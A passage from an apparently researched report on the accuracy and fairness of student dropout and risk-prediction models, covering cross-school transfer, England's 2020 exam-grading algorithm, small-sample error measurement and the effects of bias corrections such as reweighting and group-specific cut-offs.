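| Wisconsin's 2021 analysis | Black and Hispanic students | – | Black and Hispanic students get more help that they didn't need |
| Perdomo and colleagues, Wisconsin | – | – | White and better-off students and those without disabilities come ahead of others with the same risk |
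| Bird and colleagues, Virginia | Black students | White students | Some white students take places from Black students at higher risk |
| Gándara and colleagues, US colleges | Black and Hispanic students | White and Asian students | White and Asian students who will drop out more often go without |
| Jeong and colleagues, school maths | Black, Hispanic and Native American students | White and Asian students | White and Asian students who will struggle more often go without |
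| Anderson and colleagues, one university | Hispanic students (two of five models), men (three of five) | White students | White students who will not graduate more often go without |
| Hutt and colleagues, college applications | – | – | Unknown |
| Mathematica, school districts | – | – | Unknown, though predictions are less accurate for Black students |

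## Why a risk model's accuracy changes from school to school

Each error rate in the last section comes from one state, one college system or one survey. A school that adopts a model built elsewhere can't assume that the rates will stay the same. One reason is that schools define failure differently.

### What the outcome label mixes together

The Ontario college's label "unsuccessful" covers transfers and withdrawals as well as failed courses. McConvey and colleagues kept the label because the college uses it for planning.

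A model's true positive rate can change from one college to another because the mix of reasons students don't succeed differs. Suppose a model catches 80% of the students who fail academically but only 20% of those who leave for other reasons, because their records contain few clues. At a college where 70 of every 100 unsuccessful students failed academically, it catches 56 + 6 = 62 of the 100. At a college where only 20 did, it catches 16 + 16 = 32. The true positive rate falls from 62% to 32%, even though the formula and the name of the outcome are the same.

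Researchers also define the outcome differently. Gardner, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models*, count students as dropouts if they don't enrol at the same university the following autumn, even if they transferred elsewhere. Schwerter, Sabel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Course Generalizability of SRL-Aligned Predictive Models Using Digital Learning Traces*, count students as at risk if their exam grade is 3.7 or worse on the German scale, which includes some who narrowly passed.

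The label also depends on the help students received. Suppose that students with a certain record have a 40% chance of failing without help, and that one college's tutoring halves it. That college's records show a failure rate of 20%, so a model trained on them gives such students a score of 0.2. If a college without tutoring uses the model and flags everyone above 0.3, it will flag none of these students, although 40% will fail. When the college with tutoring retrains its model, the tutored students will appear low-risk, so the new model will stop flagging them. If only flagged students get tutoring, their risk will then go back up to 40%.

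To remove this effect, a school has to know who got help. The Ontario and Wisconsin records don't show this. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that no one systematically collected data on how Wisconsin's schools responded to the scores.

Predicted risk is also different from need. Suppose a student has an 80% risk of leaving because her family can no longer pay, and tutoring would lower it only to 75%. A classmate has a 40% risk because of one hard maths course, and tutoring would lower it to 15%. A list sorted by risk puts the first student on top, but tutoring would reduce her classmate's risk five times as much (25 percentage points against 5). The first student needs financial help. To rank students by need, a college would have to predict how much a particular kind of help changes each student's risk, which a model trained only on who finished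 and who didn't can't do.

### Dropout models at four universities

Gardner and colleagues tested how well models trained at one public university in the United States work at another. They trained the models on first-year students who entered before autumn 2019 and tested them on students who entered that autumn. The universities shared their trained models but not their student records. Each of the four universities tested the other three models individually, then tested the average of their predictions. The table shows how much the AUC changed compared with a model trained on the university's own students.

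| Tested at | Students who returned | One other university's model | Average of three models | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | −0.057 to −0.015 | −0.022 | about 0.016 |
| B | 57% | −0.041 to +0.004 | +0.025 | about 0.06 |
| C | 94% | −0.094 to −0.043 | −0.050 | about 0.03 |
| D | 98% | −0.039 to +0.019 | +0.003 | about 0.066 |

The loss was statistically significant in only three of the twelve single-model transfers: D's model at university A, and A's and B's models at university C. The average of three models was never significantly worse than the university's own. Gardner and colleagues conclude that a university without past data could use other universities' models and do about as well.

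The evidence for this is good at university A and weaker elsewhere. A change must be about twice its standard error to count as significant, so a real loss of 0.10 could easily have gone unnoticed at B, which is small, and at D, where few students drop out and the test therefore contains few dropouts. At C, three models lost an average of 0.05, which is close to significant.

Even if a model's AUC is the same at a new school, its old cut-off may also not work there. University B loses 43% of its first-year students and university D loses 2%. A model trained at D may rank B's students well but still give nearly all of them a low risk score, so D's cut-off would flag hardly anyone at B. Gardner and colleagues didn't test this, and they published no error rates at a cut-off.

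They also cite an older study, by Jayaprakash and colleagues (2014), that did look at how many at-risk students a model caught and missed. The model was built at a liberal arts college, where it caught 85% of at-risk students and missed 15%. At four partner institutions it caught between 61% and 84%, so it missed as many as 39%.

Models that detect emotions seem to transfer less well between schools. Ocumpaugh and colleagues (2014), as summarised by Gardner and colleagues, tested detectors of students' emotional states in tutoring software on urban, suburban and rural students. Detectors trained on one population worked poorly on another, especially when the new students were rural. This is probably because universities all record a failed course in much the same way, whereas a detector has to infer boredom or frustration from behaviour in the software, and bored or frustrated students may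 behave differently in different schools.

### Three computer science courses in Germany

Schwerter and colleagues built models for 389 students in three theoretical computer science courses at two neighbouring universities, using weekly records of exercises, study sessions and clicks. In the two courses at the first university, 62% and 56% of students were at risk. One of those courses was on logic, as was the course at the second university, where only 14% were at risk.

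At the first university, models trained on one course and used in the other predicted moderately well early and late in the term, but little better than chance in the middle. When used at the other university, the models were generally close to guessing and overestimated students' risk. The more flexible models did worst. One type had an AUC of 0.94 to 1.00 within its own course but lost that advantage when used in another, so a nearly perfect score in one course can be a sign that a model won't work well elsewhere.

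Some of this damage comes from the cut-off. If a model from the logic course with 56% at risk flagged 56% of the 148 students in the other logic course, it would flag 83 people. Only about 21 were at risk, so at least 62 flags would be false alarms, however well the model ranked students. If the courses differ only in how common failure is, the scores can be corrected with

new odds = old odds × (0.14 / 0.86) ÷ (0.56 / 0.44) ≈ old odds × 0.13,

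where the odds are the chance of failing divided by the chance of not failing. A score of 56% becomes 14%, and a score of 80% becomes 34%. To mean an even chance of failing in the new course, the old score would have to be about 89%.

Without using this formula, Schwerter and colleagues moved the cut-off to match the share of at-risk students in the new course, which substantially improved the flags. They had to assume this share was known in advance, and they call the result an optimistic upper bound. Moving the cut-off doesn't improve how the model ranks students.

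The ranking may have been less accurate because the same behaviour meant different things at the two universities. At the first, exercises earned bonus points for the exam. At the second, students needed a minimum number of points to sit the exam, and according to the instructor, many stopped handing in work once they had enough. A student who stops submitting in week 10 could therefore be giving up at the first university but already have enough points at the second.

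Training a model on many courses seems to help it handle differences between them. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) reports that with 40% of a course completed, a model trained on a single different course did not work well for any course tested. A model trained on many other courses was the best realistic option for four of the six.

Sometimes schools differ only in their mix of students, and the link between students' records and their results is the same. A developer can then give more weight to students in the training data who resemble those at the new school. *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (2025) tried this for students in Belgium and found no improvement in the predictions, apparently because the standard model already handled the differences. Reweighting would not have helped the German courses much if missed exercises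 are linked to results differently there.

### Records from before entry and from the course

Colleges that want to act in the first weeks have to rely on what they knew before a student arrived, which can be enough for a decent ranking of students by risk. *Predicting Early Dropout* (Karimi-Haghighi, Hernández-Leo and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.77 to 0.78 for university students, using only demographic data, the high school attended and the admission grade.

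A model can be less accurate for the students who most need to be identified. In *Examining Algorithmic Fairness for First-Term College Grade Prediction Models*, Yanagiura, Yano and colleagues predicted which of 2,457 first-year students at a private Japanese university would have a grade average below 2.0 after one term. Their model ranked students less accurately in the group they class as at-risk than in the lower-risk group. It also underestimated the real risk for at-risk students with low predicted risk, which it did not do in the other group. It would therefore miss some students who are likely to get low grades. Adding 33 measures of general skills, collected in the first weeks, made the model slightly more accurate for both groups but did not close the gap.

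Data from the course itself may help more. In *Balancing Act*, Cheng, Pei and Liu (2025) predicted which of 215 students in Advanced Placement statistics, a college-level course, at seven Indiana high schools would score below 3 on the final exam. One set of models used only background information such as race, gender and eligibility for free or reduced-price lunch. Others added data on students' practice for the first assignment, in November, or for the first two. Cheng and colleagues found that the practice data reduced the bias that comes from relying on demographics, and that the models were already accurate and fair after the first assignment.

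That result is encouraging but rests on few students. Only about 25 of the 215 were neither white nor Asian, and about 33 were eligible for cheaper lunches. The study also left out everyone who withdrew from the class or completed fewer than two assignments, the students a teacher would worry about first.

The value of course data also depends on whether a student is new or returning. Schwerter and colleagues cite Bird and colleagues (2025), who found that administrative records predict well for returning students, while activity in the online course platform adds most for new students, who have no college history. A college with many first-time students therefore loses more accuracy by relying on old records. McConvey and colleagues note that vendors often deliver scores at enrolment and that colleges may have to buy another licence to update them during the term.

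Even when two schools want to use the same data, they may store or record it differently. The second German university hosted its lecture slides and forum on an outside site, so the researchers had no click data for that course. The Ontario college had records of whether students were the first in their family to attend college for only 47% of them.

Gardner and colleagues spent a year agreeing on a common data format with their four universities, and dropped information that the universities recorded too differently. They replaced missing scores on the SAT, a college entrance test, with the median score. This is a common method, but if most students at a college never took the test, it makes them all look average, and the score does little to help a model tell them apart. The good results therefore apply to universities that have already done this preparation, and a college that installs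 someone else's model without it may get less accurate predictions.

### England's exam grades in 2020

Some models use data about a student's school as inputs, as Wisconsin's did. England relied on school data much more heavily in 2020, when the government cancelled the summer exams because of the pandemic. The exams regulator, Ofqual, had to produce grades for GCSEs, which pupils normally take at 16, and A levels, which they take at 18 and universities use for admission.

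Teachers submitted the grade each pupil would most likely have got and ranked the pupils within each grade. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains that these grades were too generous to use unchanged. They would have raised the share of A-level grades at A*, the top grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%.

Ofqual's model predicted how many of each grade a school should get in a subject, based on the school's past results and how this year's pupils had done in earlier exams. The teachers' ranking then decided who got which grade. Suppose a school has 20 pupils in A-level history, 10% of its pupils have usually got an A, and this year's pupils are about as strong as before. If the teachers gave five A's, roughly the top two pupils would keep theirs and the next three would drop to a B. A pupil who was much better than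 anyone the school had taught before could lose a grade because of other people's results.

If a school had fewer than 15 pupils in a subject, counting both current and past entries, the model put more weight on teachers' grades because, according to Ofqual, no statistical model can reliably predict grades for very small groups. Teachers' grades tended to be generous, so pupils in small classes did better on average. Ofqual found that in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the model would have placed more than 90% of pupils within one grade of their real 2019 result, but this test left out schools with fewer than 10 pupils in the subject.

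Whether poorer pupils lost out depends on the comparison. The table uses data from Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020), which divides A-level pupils into three groups of about equal size.

| Share of grades | Lower status | Middle | Higher status |
|---|---|---|---|
| C or above: exams in 2019 | 72.6% | 77.2% | 80.3% |
| C or above: teachers' grades, 2020 | 85.0% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
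| C or above: calculated grades, 2020 | 74.6% | 78.2% | 81.0% |
| A or above: exams in 2019 | 20.0% | 24.0% | 27.6% |
| A or above: teachers' grades, 2020 | 31.4% | 35.8% | 39.7% |
| A or above: calculated grades, 2020 | 21.0% | 24.6% | 28.3% |

The model cut the share of grades at C or above by 10.4 percentage points for the lower group and 8.3 for the higher. At A or above, it cut slightly more from the higher group (11.4 points against 10.4), but the lower group lost a larger proportion of the grades its teachers had given at that level (33% against 29%). Compared with the 2019 exams, however, all three groups gained, and the lower group gained most. Ofqual warns against firm conclusions because teachers tend to overestimate disadvantaged pupils more and schools differed in how generous they were. The averages also can't show what happened to strong pupils at schools with weak results.

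The algorithm gave state school pupils lower grades than private school pupils, which *Beyond “Biased or Not”* (Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi, 2026) cites as evidence of bias. But private school pupils usually get better exam results too, so the gap alone doesn't show that the algorithm was unfair. The small-class rule is a stronger reason for concern, because private schools tend to teach smaller groups and their pupils would have kept more of their teachers' generous grades.

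Pupils' final grade was the higher of their teacher's grade and the calculated grade, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). A summary of Ofqual's equality analysis, in FE News' *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level* (2020), suggests that the calculated grades would have matched the usual relationship between pupils' backgrounds and their results more closely than the final grades did. Ofqual took this as a sign that the model had not introduced bias. But a model built to reproduce past results will do well on that test even if those results were unfair.

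Ofqual's algorithm in England awarded grades, whereas early warning systems are used to allocate support. If an early warning system underestimates a student because of the school's history, the student may have an unnecessary meeting with a counsellor. The same error in Ofqual's algorithm would have lowered the student's grade, and the student would have had to sit an exam in the autumn to prove it wrong.

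### How much of a gap is chance

Even if a model worked equally well everywhere, its measured error rates would differ between schools, because each school has only a few failing students. If a class has four students who will fail and the model catches three, its true positive rate is 75%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying rates that fit this result reasonably well, runs from about 19% to 99%. If the model's underlying rate were only 19%, there would still be a 2.5% chance that it caught at least three of the four.

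| Caught | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 75% | 19% to 99% |
| 15 of 20 | 75% | 51% to 91% |
| 30 of 40 | 75% | 59% to 87% |
| 300 of 400 | 75% | 70% to 79% |

Comparisons between classes are even less reliable. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of catching any failing student, and two classes have four failing students each. In 29% of such pairs, the catch rates will differ by 50 points or more, such as 75% in one class and 25% in the other. A headteacher seeing those rates would probably think that the model worked in one class and not in the other.

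Choi and colleagues simulated the same problem for demographic groups. They gave a small group and everyone else identical error rates, so any measured gap was due to chance. In one setting, the small group had 10 of the 1,000 students, and the gap in false positive rates ranged from −0.115 to +0.188 in the middle 90% of simulations. Since 30% of students were real cases, only seven in the small group could be wrongly flagged. Each mistake changed the group's rate by 14 percentage points, so the range is roughly as wide as the difference between no mistakes and two.

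Even with larger samples, it can still be unclear whether a model's accuracy differs between groups. Choi and colleagues also trained a model on the records of 3,630 students, tested it on 30% of them, and compared women with men. The model missed 67.9% of the women who dropped out and 61.6% of the men. The interval for this 6-point gap ran from −3 to +15 points, so there may be no gap, or quite a large one. They recommend publishing such intervals with every comparison between groups, and found no audits of algorithmic bias that had done so.

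One suggested method for small groups is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws students at random from the data, allowing repeats, and checks how much the result varies. This helps with measures like the AUC, but it can't add information that the data lack. If a model catches all four failing students in a class, it also catches every failing student in each redrawn sample, so the bootstrap shows no uncertainty, even though the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 40% to 100%.

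### ABROCA in small samples

ABROCA, the area between two groups' ROC curves that Hutt and colleagues used to compare college applicants, is especially sensitive to chance. As a formula, it is

ABROCA = ∫ |TPR₁(*x*) − TPR₂(*x*)| d*x*, for false positive rates *x* from 0 to 1,

where TPR₁ and TPR₂ are the two groups' true positive rates at the same false positive rate. If one group's curve is higher everywhere, ABROCA equals the difference between the two AUCs. If the curves cross, the AUC difference can hide a problem. Suppose that the model is better for girls at strict cut-offs, with an area of 0.05 between the curves, and better for boys at lenient ones, again with an area of 0.05. The AUCs are then equal, but ABROCA is 0.10.

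ABROCA uses the absolute value of the gap between two groups' ROC curves, so random differences between the curves add up instead of cancelling out. In *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025), Borchers and Baker measured this effect by simulating two groups of students with the same underlying curve and a true AUC of 0.8. The true ABROCA was therefore zero, but the median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 students in the test, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000.

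The 95% range for 100 students started at 0.03, above zero, so a researcher who read it as a confidence interval would wrongly conclude that the model was biased. Chance had an even larger effect when one group or one outcome made up 90% of the data, as is common in dropout prediction. Borchers and Baker used a simple model with a single predictor, and real data may behave differently, but their numbers are a useful benchmark. An ABROCA of 0.08 in a test on 100 students is what a school should expect from a fair model.

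Gardner and colleagues' measure of fairness has a similar weakness. They divided students into four groups by sex and by whether they belonged to an underrepresented minority, then took the difference between the highest and lowest AUC. That difference is almost always above zero, because four uncertain estimates are almost never exactly equal. At university A, the gap was 0.14, about three times what chance would typically produce, judging by the published standard errors. At university C, it was 0.12, and chance alone could produce about 0.08.

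### Pooling years and classes

When a class has too few failing students to measure a model's accuracy precisely, a school can combine several years of data. If a class has four failing students a year, five years give 20, and the interval for a measured rate of 75% shrinks from 80 points to 40. Ten years give 40 students and an interval of 28 points. A school can also pool its classes from the same year, which takes less time.

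Pooling only works if the model performs equally well in every group. If it catches 90% of failing students in half the classes and 60% in the other half, and the classes are the same size, the pooled rate is 75%, which is wrong for every class. Pooling years has the same problem if a school changes its grading, attendance codes or tutoring halfway through the ten years, because the average then mixes two different situations. Gardner and colleagues excluded records after autumn 2019 to avoid predicting outcomes for terms that the pandemic disrupted.

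Combining demographic groups can also hide differences between them. When Gardner and colleagues compared students by sex alone or by minority status alone, the gaps were considerably smaller than when they used both. The Ontario college's data has a single category for non-binary students, those who preferred not to state their gender and those with missing data. Even so, the category had only 154 people in fifteen years, so about 38 were in the test data. It is too small to give reliable error rates and too mixed to describe any of the people in it.

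One compromise is to calculate a rate for each class and pull it towards the average of all classes, strongly for small classes and only slightly for large ones. This keeps one student from making the results for a class with four failing students look perfect or hopeless. But it also hides real failures of the model in a class until several years of records have built up.

More data doesn't correct a wrong label, either. Another fifteen years of records from the Ontario college would give a very precise estimate of how many "unsuccessful" students the model catches, but students who had transferred would still be counted as unsuccessful.

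## What corrections for unequal errors achieve

More records make a gap in error rates easier to measure but don't close it. Closing it requires changing the training data, the training objective, or how the scores are used. None of these changes can close every gap, because groups with different failure rates can't have both equal error rates and equally reliable flags. Most corrections reduce one kind of error for a group by increasing the other.

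### Reweighting and resampling

Reweighting gives some students more influence on the training than others. A student's weight depends on his or her group and outcome:

weight = (group's share of students × outcome's share of students) ÷ share of students with both.

Suppose 60 of the 200 students in a school's smaller group fail, and 80 of the 800 students in its larger group fail. Overall, 14% fail. A failing student in the smaller group gets a weight of 0.2 × 0.14 ÷ 0.06 = 0.47, and one in the larger group gets 0.8 × 0.14 ÷ 0.08 = 1.4. In the weighted data, 14% of each group fails, so the model can't learn that one group fails more often.

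*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a logistic regression with the group as an input, the weights multiply each student's predicted odds of failing by the overall odds divided by the group's odds. In the imaginary school, a student in the smaller group with a real risk of 40% gets a score of 20%, and a student in the larger group with the same risk gets 49%. With a cutoff of 30%, the school flags only the second student.

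Ionescu and colleagues measured the effect of reweighting on 3,000 simulated datasets. When a fifth of the people belonged to a group with a higher base rate (13.5% against 10%), the model missed 36.8% of that group's cases after reweighting, up from 30.7%. The gap between the two groups' miss rates shrank from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1, but about three-quarters of that reduction came from the rise in the smaller group's miss rate. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the gap would have thought the correction worked without harming either group.

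The simulation uses health examples and a model with an AUC of 0.96, far better than the school models in earlier sections. The size of the effect may therefore differ in schools, but its direction follows from the weights. In Wisconsin, where non-white students already ranked behind white students with the same real risk, reweighting by race would probably have pushed them further back. Reweighting could help if the records understate how often a group struggles, because the group's low base rate would then be an error in the data.

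Gándara and colleagues reweighted their national sample of college students, giving extra weight to Black, Hispanic and multiracial students who had earned a degree. This did little to reduce the unequal errors in their main model, which suggests that a shortage of such students in the training data was not a major cause of them. Their other method worked better. It shifts the values of inputs such as native language and family composition until the groups' distributions overlap, which makes race harder to infer from them. This reduced the gaps for Black students most, but only partly reduced the model's tendency to favour Asian students. Both methods lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points.

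Developers also resample, usually because failures are rarer than successes. McConvey and colleagues added synthetic students with the rarer outcome to the training data for the Ontario replica. Balancing the data makes failure look more common than it is. The researchers then calibrated the scores on records without synthetic students, which probably undid much of this effect. Calibration reduced false alarms among domestic students from 12.5% to 7.9% but raised missed students from 37.4% to 43.8%. Among international students, missed students rose from 41.3% to 56.3%. Calibration, which many developers would treat as routine, therefore widened the gap in missed students between the two groups from 3.9 points to 12.5.

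### Race, sex and income as inputs

Leaving race, sex and income out of a model is simpler than changing any weights. Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues (2023) recommend this in *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables*. They want schools to keep the data to check a model's errors by group, but not to use it to make predictions. BrightBytes and Infinite Campus follow this approach, while PowerSchool's risk model uses demographic inputs.

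One argument against including homelessness as an input is that it can make predictions less useful to staff. If homeless students are often absent, a model that uses both homelessness and attendance may give much of the weight to homelessness and less to attendance, although a school can do more about attendance. A homeless student who starts attending regularly may also keep a high risk score, because the homelessness input has not changed.

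Another argument is that the outcome itself may be biased. Baker and colleagues describe a study in which adding race to a model made its predictions of course grades more accurate. Among students with identical assignment grades and participation, those from a historically disadvantaged group got lower course grades. A model with race as an input would learn this pattern, and warning the instructor that these students are at risk would not change the grading. The model could also underestimate the risk for a wealthy white student who is failing classes.

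Demographic categories are also crude. In Seattle, nearly 40% of Black students speak a language other than English at home, so an average for all Black students describes many of them poorly.

The argument about attendance is strongest when the software shows staff the reasons for a score. If the school uses the score only to rank students, and a counsellor can look up attendance separately, it matters much less which input the model weights heavily.

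Those who want to keep the inputs argue that leaving them out doesn't remove the differences. McConvey and colleagues note that postal code, first language and funding source can carry the same information. Baker and colleagues agree and object to such proxies too, but they distinguish them from inputs like absence, which raise any student's risk of failing. A postal code is a proxy if it predicts failure only because of who lives there. Proxies and direct risks can be hard to tell apart, since living in a certain neighbourhood can also mean a long journey to school.

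Leaving out an input can also hide differences in risk. Suppose two groups of 100 students have the same grades and attendance, but 20 fail in one group and 30 in the other. A model that doesn't use group as an input gives all 200 students a risk of 25%. If the cut-off is 28%, it flags nobody and misses all 50 students who fail. A model that does use group flags the whole second group, which catches the 30 who fail but raises 70 false alarms. It seems reasonable to offer that whole group tutoring, but not to exclude it from an advanced class.

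In *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) compared models trained with and without gender, minority status, financial need and being the first in the family to go to college, at a large US university with 93,457 residential and 24,198 online students. For online students, the model with these attributes missed 32.7% of dropouts and wrongly flagged 17.6% of the students who stayed, compared with 32.9% and 17.7% for the model without them. For residential students, both error rates were the same with and without the attributes, to a tenth of a percentage point.

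The four inputs alone hardly predicted dropout at this university, so there was little accuracy to lose by removing them. Yu and colleagues also checked whether the remaining inputs could predict the removed ones, and found that they could do so only for gender. But their data didn't include postal code or first language, the proxies people worry about most, so this doesn't settle the argument about proxies.

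Other tests mostly had similar results. Gándara and colleagues cite a study of Virginia's community colleges in which leaving these inputs out changed accuracy by less than 1%. Of the studies that Baker and colleagues review, one found that adding race made predictions of college grades much better, one found that demographic data made them worse, and two found no real benefit. Baker and colleagues suspect that demographic inputs help more when a model has little other data. A school with good records of grades and attendance will therefore probably lose little accuracy by leaving demographic inputs out of the model. It will still need the demographic data to find out whom the model misses.

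### Penalties during training

A model trains by adjusting its parameters until a penalty for wrong predictions is as low as possible. Developers can add a second penalty for unequal errors:

total penalty = penalty for wrong predictions + λ × penalty for unequal errors,

where λ sets how much equality counts. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Prediction of Students’ Summative Performance Changes Using Online Learning Behavior Data*, did this with 4,834 users of Math Nation, an online maths platform for American schools. They aimed for treatment equality, which holds if the false alarm rate divided by the missed-student rate is the same in every group.

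Treatment equality is a weak standard because a model can satisfy it while making each kind of error twice as often in one group as in another. If a model wrongly flags 10% and misses 20% in one group, and wrongly flags 20% and misses 40% in another, the ratio of false positives to false negatives is 0.5 in both.

Liu and colleagues scored the model from 0 to 1 on gender, race, Hispanic origin and eligibility for free lunches, with 1 meaning equal ratios, and averaged the four scores.

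| | No penalty | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.947 | 0.500 |
| Free lunches | 0.511 | 0.615 |
| Race | 0.500 | 0.691 |
| Hispanic origin | 0.647 | 0.963 |
| Average | 0.651 | 0.693 |
| AUC | 0.789 | 0.758 |

The average improved a little, but the score for gender fell by almost half, which a school that looked only at the average would miss. The four scores also don't show whether the model missed fewer students or raised fewer false alarms, because a change in either rate can improve a ratio. Here, choosing an ordinary neural network with no penalty would have equalised the ratios much more than the penalty did. Its average was 0.951, but its accuracy was 69.8%, compared with 73.8% for the uncorrected model.

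The same study offers some evidence for including demographic data. With it, the accuracy of logistic regression rose from 67.4% to 73.8% and one other model gained about 5 points, but the other four models gained a point or less.

Gándara and colleagues tested two corrections to the training, which generally reduced the gaps more than changes to the data did. The most effective one retrains the model repeatedly, adjusting the weights of the training examples each time, until the model meets a limit on unfairness. It reduced the number of successful Black and Hispanic students whom the model wrongly flagged, more so for Hispanic students, but it didn't close the gaps, and it lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points.

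The second method uses another model to correct the original model's predictions. It narrowed the gaps in error rates and missed fewer white students who went on to drop out, but its results varied more from one split of the data to the next. It also raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points. A fairness constraint normally lowers accuracy, so the gain probably has another cause, and someone should reproduce the result before a college relies on it.

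Both methods, like the changes to the data, require the developer to sort everyone into one privileged and one unprivileged category. The privileged category included both Asian and white students, although the uncorrected model wrongly flagged white students twice as often as Asian students. Correcting the gap between the two categories does not necessarily close gaps within them.

### Separate cut-offs for two groups

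A school can also leave the model unchanged and adjust how it uses the scores, most simply by giving each group its own cut-off. McConvey and colleagues tried this on the Ontario replica as a variation on one of their six corrections. They flagged domestic students above 60% risk and international students above 40%, instead of using the college's original cut-off of about 50% for everyone.

| | Share flagged | False alarm rate | Missed-student rate |
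|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic students, 50% | 24.4% | 7.9% | 43.8% |
| Domestic students, 60% | 20.6% | 5.2% | 49.9% |
| International students, 50% | 8.4% | 1.9% | 56.3% |
| International students, 40% | 11.9% | 4.3% | 46.2% |

For domestic students, the higher cut-off lowered the false alarm rate by 2.7 points and raised the missed-student rate by 6.1 points. In the test set of 42,138 students, this comes to about 430 fewer false alarms and 510 more missed students. International students had about 360 more false alarms and 280 fewer missed students.

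The correction is a clear success by the measures from the first section. The gap in false alarms fell from 6 points to 1 and the gap in missed students from 12.5 to 4, so the model came much closer to equalized odds. But it also missed about 230 more students in total. Of the roughly 940 domestic students who lost their flag, 54% did not complete their programme, compared with 44% of the 640 international students who gained one. If a flag brings help, the college moved help from students who were more likely to need it to students who were less likely to. It would also treat a domestic and an international student with the same 50% risk differently, and would have to explain this to both.

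### What a college can change in a model it bought

Gándara and colleagues didn't test corrections to the output, because these often work less well and changing a finished prediction is controversial. But for a college that buys its model, correcting the output may be the only option. According to McConvey and colleagues, vendors' contracts generally forbid access to a model's training procedure, parameters and structure. The college can choose what data it sends, set cut-offs and change flags. The Ontario college's platform picked the type of model automatically. The college's data scientists could not adjust that choice and could improve the model only by adding new inputs.

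The replica that the researchers built from the college's 168,550 records has one model for domestic students and one for international students. The researchers treated it as a sealed box and applied six corrections to its output:

- GetFair looks for one cut-off for everybody that gives the best mix of accuracy and equal flag rates.
- Decoupled classifiers use a small extra model for each group to convert the old scores into new ones.
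- The reject option changes only borderline predictions, with a risk between 40% and 60%. It takes members of a "deprived" group off the list and puts everyone else on it.
- Modification with bias scores (MBS) guesses a student's group from the score. It reverses predictions when this guess is fairly confident and the prediction itself is uncertain.
- Bias mitigation trains a second model on the college's records to estimate how each prediction would change if the student were in another group. It then replaces the predictions that seem most biased in an "unprivileged" group.
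- Group-balanced conformal prediction (GBCP) gives each group its own cut-off so that the same share of every group gets a flag. The researchers set this share at half.

Each correction was run separately for age, gender and residency. Each cell gives the false alarm rate, then the missed-student rate, both in per cent.

| | Domestic | International | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 7.9 / 43.8 | 1.9 / 56.3 | 3.4 / 56.1 | 6.9 / 40.6 |
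| GetFair | 5.2 / 49.9 | 1.9 / 56.4 | 2.3 / 60.9 | 5.1 / 45.0 |
| Decoupled classifiers | 7.9 / 43.8 | 1.9 / 56.3 | 3.4 / 56.1 | 6.9 / 40.6 |
| Reject option | 11.7 / 38.4 | 1.7 / 58.2 | 5.9 / 49.6 | 10.6 / 34.1 |
| MBS | 7.9 / 43.8 | 2.2 / 55.1 | 0.2 / 83.7 | 0.5 / 73.4 |
| Bias mitigation | 7.9 / 43.8 | 1.0 / 77.3 | 3.4 / 56.1 | 6.9 / 40.6 |
| GBCP | 37.1 / 16.4 | 50.0 / 8.7 | 40.7 / 12.1 | 36.5 / 11.8 |

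Nearly every change in this table lowers one of a group's two error rates and raises the other. Decoupled classifiers changed only 23 of the 42,138 predictions for age and none for gender or residency. GetFair raised the cut-off, so it produced fewer false alarms and missed more students among women, men and domestic students.

GetFair also gave an odd result when the researchers put more weight on equality, returning to roughly the original cut-off. They attribute this to the limits of a single cut-off, but the search itself may have failed. A cut-off so high that nobody is flagged would make the flag rates equal, at zero, and a search that weighted only equality should have found it.

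MBS brought the false alarm rates of men and women within half a percentage point of each other by removing most of the flags. The share of women flagged fell from 12% to 4%, and the share of men from 23% to 9%. This removed about 1,450 false alarms but also about 3,400 correct flags, and accuracy fell from 83.9% to 79.3%. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre", meaning that the figures on a college's dashboard converge while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse. When the researchers applied the same method with the same limit to residency, it flagged every student, so they had to loosen the limit.

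GBCP, by contrast, caught most of the students who were going to struggle but flagged about half of all students. In the researchers' example of a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks. This result depends on the researchers' choice of a 50% target. With a target of 18%, the list would have been about as long as before, but domestic students would have lost places on it to international students, who fail to complete about half as often.

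### When the smaller group counts as disadvantaged

The reject option and bias mitigation both require choosing a group to favour, and the researchers' versions favour the smallest. For residency, that meant international students. The replica already predicted success for 91.6% of them, compared with 75.6% of domestic students, and both corrections widened this gap.

Bias mitigation changed 706 predictions, all by taking international students off the list. Based on the published rates, about 580 of these students did not complete their programme, so roughly four in five of the removed flags were correct. The share of struggling international students the college would miss rose from 56% to 77%. The researchers repeated the procedure with 20 different random starting points, and the same thing happened every time.

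They then reran both methods, this time favouring the group with the lowest predicted success. The reject option favoured domestic students, which gave the separate cut-offs described above. Bias mitigation changed nothing, because the rest of its procedure also depends on the group in need of correction being small.

Calling international students "advantaged" makes sense if a flag is a burden, since very few of them were falsely flagged. If a flag brings help, they were worse off than domestic students even before any correction, because the model missed more of those who struggled. Both methods treat a prediction of success as the favourable outcome, so they "help" students by removing their flags. A college that offers tutoring to flagged students would want the opposite. The favourable outcome can't be calculated from the scores, so someone who knows what the flag is for has to choose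 it.

### The students of unknown gender

The college groups non-binary students and students with no recorded gender into a single category of 154 students, 42 of whom were in the test set. The published rates are consistent with 18 of those 42 having succeeded and 24 not.

| | Wrongly flagged, of 18 | Missed, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction, decoupled classifiers, bias mitigation | 6 | 7 |
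| GetFair, reject option | 5 | 10 |
| MBS | 0 | 16 |
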